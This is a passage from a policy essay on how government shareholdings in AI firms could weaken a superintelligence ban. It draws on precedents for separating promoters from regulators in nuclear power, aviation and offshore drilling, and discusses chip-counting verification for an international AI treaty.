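The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for another form of public ownership, in which public institutions build and run their own AI models. A government could stop its own project without compensating anyone or winning a shareholder vote. But private labs would continue unless the law stopped them too, and officials who had built a public model might not want to abandon it.

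Of the three kinds of shareholding, a golden share would interfere least with a ban. But its terms would have to cover the right decisions, and each new lab would have to issue one. The state would also have to be willing to use its veto, and a president who had promised to help the industry grow could hold one over every lab without ever using it.

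## Separating the investor from the regulator

A state that keeps its AI shares can still try to separate the officials who judge whether AI is dangerous from those who manage the shares. The critics' fourth premise is that no such separation removes the effect of a stake. Several governments have tried separation in other industries, usually after a disaster, by splitting an agency that both promoted and regulated an industry.

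### Nuclear power in the United States

According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954 to continue the nuclear weapons programme, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from radiation. In the 1960s a growing number of critics thought its safety rules were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the law that split the commission on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over safety the following January, and the promotional work later passed to the Department of Energy.

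The new regulator kept some of its predecessor's habits. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the President's commission on the accident found that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing plants to put safety first. When a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

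Later the NRC faced the opposite complaint. In May 2025 President Trump blamed the agency for the near-halt in reactor building in an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Only two reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, compared with 133 authorised in the previous 24 years and since completed. If Trump is right about the cause, the split produced the kind of regulator a ban requires, one willing to stop an industry from growing. But safety advocates blame cheap natural gas and a lack of finance, and the accident also made regulators more cautious.

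Trump's order partly restored the duty that Congress had removed in 1974. It made "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, alongside reactor safety, and gave AI's demand for electricity as one reason. Congress had already told the NRC in a 2024 law not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that Trump then fired a Democratic commissioner, the White House began reviewing the agency's draft rules, and an Energy Department adviser joined the committee steering its reform. Three current officials said the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. The NRC (2026) describes itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety". Whatever the effect on safety, a president greatly weakened a 50-year-old separation within a year, without repealing the law that created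 it.

### Aviation, offshore drilling and Fukushima

Until 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. In May of that year, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Congress removed the promotional duty five months later. But the agency still relied on manufacturers' expertise, and it let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

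The Minerals Management Service is a closer parallel to a government with AI shares, because it leased the American seabed to oil companies and collected royalties from them while overseeing the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that the agency had always had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said that the desire for income had led to "revenue trumping safety".

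The Interior Department split the agency's work among three offices, one each for royalties, leasing and safety. The commission's co-chairs thought an early version of the split did not go far enough, because every division still reported to the same senior official (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

A single agency again handles both leasing and safety. In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would merge the two bureaus to speed up drilling permits, as Newsday reported, and the order followed in July. The secretary argued in the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* that the bureaus duplicated each other's management and computer systems, and that mistakes by companies, not the old agency's structure, had caused the disaster. Democrats in Congress asked federal auditors whether the department was "collapsing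 the firewall" between development and safety, and objected to a proposed 20% cut in the bureaus' staff (Rep. Huffman's office's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

The order left the royalty office separate, expressly to avoid a conflict of interest. The administration wanted more drilling and saw little value in separating promotion from safety, but it still accepted that the people who collect the money should not also be the regulators. A separation between AI regulators and the people who manage the state's AI shares might last for the same reason.

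Japan made the most effective split between promoter and regulator, in nuclear power. Before the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 an independent commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, replaced the agency. Reactors had to meet the authority's new standards before they could restart, and from September 2013 none ran for almost two years, although the country had to pay for imported fuel. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it.

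The disaster had also turned the public against nuclear power, and courts and local governors kept some reactors closed, so not all of the credit belongs to the new structure. In 2023 parliament moved the 60-year limit on a reactor's life out of the authority's law and into one that the industry ministry administers. The ministry can now allow some reactors to run past 60 years, though they still have to pass the authority's safety reviews.

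### What international norms require

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member country to ensure "an effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The convention does not require the two to be in different ministries, and it relies on review by other members instead of penalties. Japan was already a member when its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy.

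The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advises governments to separate their role as owners of companies from their role as market regulators, mainly to stop state-owned companies from gaining an unfair advantage over private competitors. Its guidelines are voluntary and apply to companies the state controls, so they would not cover a 9.9% stake in Intel with no seat on the board.

No treaty has an equivalent of Article 8 for AI. Tech Policy Press published a proposal in July 2026 that would go further than either norm. A ring-fenced fund would hold any state shares in AI companies, and no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI could manage it. The proposal would cap or suspend the fund's votes. This would protect regulators from the temptations of ownership, but the state would give up the control that some supporters of public ownership want.

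### Carrigan's evidence on agencies with several purposes

The most systematic evidence comes from Christopher Carrigan, who teaches public policy at George Washington University. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) tested the common belief that agencies fail because they have conflicting jobs. The book developed from Carrigan's 2012 dissertation, which used White House ratings from 2002 to 2008 of how far 1,062 federal programmes at 144 agencies had achieved their goals.

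| What the agency does | Agencies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about nine points lower than the rest. The gap stayed about the same when Carrigan adjusted for the agencies' funding and political leanings, or for differences between departments. This supports the critics, but the combined agencies did about equally badly on regulation (49.0) and on their other work (48.2). If they had been sacrificing regulation to promote an industry, they should have scored lower on regulation than on their other work.

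In a follow-up article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan explains that agencies struggle most when they have to support and restrain the same target, partly because their staff become unsure what matters most. This confusion could make agencies worse at both jobs.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of leniency. A regulator that set itself easy goals could score well while letting companies do as they liked. Politics also affected the results, since the Bush administration gave markedly higher scores to more conservative agencies.

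Carrigan nonetheless doubts that splitting an agency always helps. The government created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 because the two bureaus that previously shared its offshore work had failed to coordinate. The agency's royalty collectors had different skills and computer systems from the safety staff and mostly worked in a different part of the country, so Carrigan thinks collecting royalties had little effect on regulation. He puts more weight on Congress and successive presidents, who pushed for more offshore oil from the mid-1990s and would have put the same pressure on a separate safety agency.

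He also warned that governments might go through "an oscillating cycle between breakups and mergers", breaking agencies up to address conflicts of interest, then merging them to improve coordination. The 2026 merger fits that prediction. A superintelligence ban might have to last through several such reorganisations.

### The Commerce Department

The US Commerce Department combines more roles in AI than the Minerals Management Service did in oil. It holds the government's Intel shares, licenses exports of AI chips, promotes American exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is responsible for all of this. The department therefore both supports and restrains the same industry, which is the combination Carrigan found most damaging.

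His doubts about splitting agencies apply to tasks that depend on each other. Export licensing and model testing may be such tasks, because licensing officials need to know what a foreign lab could build with the chips it wants to buy. Managing shares requires almost no coordination with either, so Congress could move the Intel shares into a separate fund without making the department's other work much harder.

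Suppose the testing centre found that a new model could improve itself without human help, and recommended stopping all similar projects. At present, that advice would go to a secretary who negotiated the Intel stake and would have to explain a fall in its value. If investing and regulating were properly separated, the centre's director would have a fixed term and could publish the finding and send it to Congress without the secretary's approval. The managers of the Intel shares would learn of the finding when everyone else did, so they could not delay the report or sell before it came out.

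Congress would then get more reliable advice, but the government would have just as much to lose by following it. And as the NRC's experience shows, a president who disliked the advice might find ways to control the centre anyway.

### Reaching the people who would pass a ban

Legislators and heads of government would enact a ban, and separating agencies from one another does not constrain them. In the Groningen case, the mining regulator gave the right advice in January 2013 and the cabinet overruled it. To influence people at that level, a reform has to change what they would lose or when they have to decide.

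Selling the Intel stake would not remove the government's interest in taxes or its promises to the industry. Officials who sold shortly before announcing a ban would also be exploiting inside information at the buyers' expense. They could avoid this by setting a timetable for the sale before any ban was likely. The Treasury did something similar in 2010, when it used prearranged trading plans to sell the Citigroup shares it had acquired in the financial crisis. Congress would also have to forbid new purchases to stop a later administration from buying back in.

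A blind trust works by keeping owners from knowing what they own. The public and the government already know that the government owns Intel shares, so a trust would achieve little until its manager replaced them with other investments. Moving the money into a broad index fund would help more. If a ban halved the value of AI companies, including Intel, the government's $24 billion Intel stake would lose $12 billion, but the same money in a fund with 30% in AI would lose $3.6 billion.

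Congress could afford Prohibition once it had the income tax to replace revenue from alcohol taxes. The United States earns so little from chip tariffs that it would hardly need to replace that revenue, but a Gulf state that relied on income from its data centres would. Other members of a treaty could pay it to join. In 1990 the countries in the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. Such payments would have to continue for as long as the ban did, and the recipient could threaten to leave whenever it wanted more.

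A legislature could pass a ban that would take effect automatically if independent testers found a specified danger, such as a model that could automate AI research. Legislators would then vote before knowing whether or when the ban would cost the state anything. If the ban would cut the value of the state's shares by $50 billion and the testers had a 20% chance of finding the danger, the expected loss at the time of the vote would be $10 billion. Once the testers reported the danger, the ban would remain in force unless a majority voted to stop it.

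Congress has had mixed success with automatic rules. Members used to protect military bases in their own districts, so from 1988 Congress let independent commissions choose which bases to close. Each list took effect unless Congress voted it down, and in five rounds Congress never did. A 1985 law also imposed automatic spending cuts if the budget deficit exceeded fixed targets, but Congress loosened the targets two years later and abandoned them in 1990. Congress had to accept each base closure only once, whereas the deficit law required new sacrifices every year. A superintelligence ban would be more like the deficit law, because the reward for lifting it would keep growing.

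### Promises between rival states

These reforms might not reassure a foreign government. Beijing could not easily tell whether an American testing centre was independent, and Washington would have even less reason to trust a separation between agencies that all answer to the Communist Party. An international ban therefore needs a way for each side to check what the other does, whatever its motives.

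The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on counting chips and monitoring their use. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how advanced chips could be counted. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and governments would report where their chips and chipmaking machines were. Chips suited to data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, except for limited time in transit. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips at undeclared sites, and for chips without the required features at declared sites.

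Inspectors would not find every missing chip, so the treaty's success would depend on how much a country could do with the chips it hid. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the times would be roughly as follows:

| Hidden chips | Time to reach the treaty's limit (10²⁴) | Time to reach 1,000 times the limit (10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

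Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require. If it took 10²⁷ operations, a government that hid 1,000 chips would be breaking the treaty without posing much immediate danger. Better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, which is why the draft also restricts research. Those restrictions would be much harder to verify, because a few researchers can work on an algorithm without using many chips.

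Good inspections would make a government's financial motives less important. Suppose a government expected to gain $1 trillion if a secret project succeeded and lose the same amount through sanctions if inspectors discovered it. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery was below 50%. If the government also expected to make $24 billion on its AI shares, that threshold would rise to 50.6%. The quality of inspections would therefore matter far more to China than whether Washington still owned part of Intel.

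Inspections cannot stop a country from openly leaving a treaty. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice, so there was no violation to detect. A country that left an AI treaty could expel the inspectors and start training on the chips it had declared. With 100,000 of them, it would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁷ operations, and other countries could use that time to impose sanctions or restart their own programmes. With a million, it would need only about a month. A treaty that limited how many chips each country could keep would therefore give the others more warning.

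A government's stake in AI matters more for open withdrawal from a treaty than for cheating on it, because better inspections would not reduce the temptation to leave. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress, but they cannot repeal a statute alone. If Congress also banned superintelligence in domestic law, a president who left the treaty would still need Congress's consent to make the research legal. China's leaders face no comparable check, so Washington would have to rely more on keeping China's stock of chips small.
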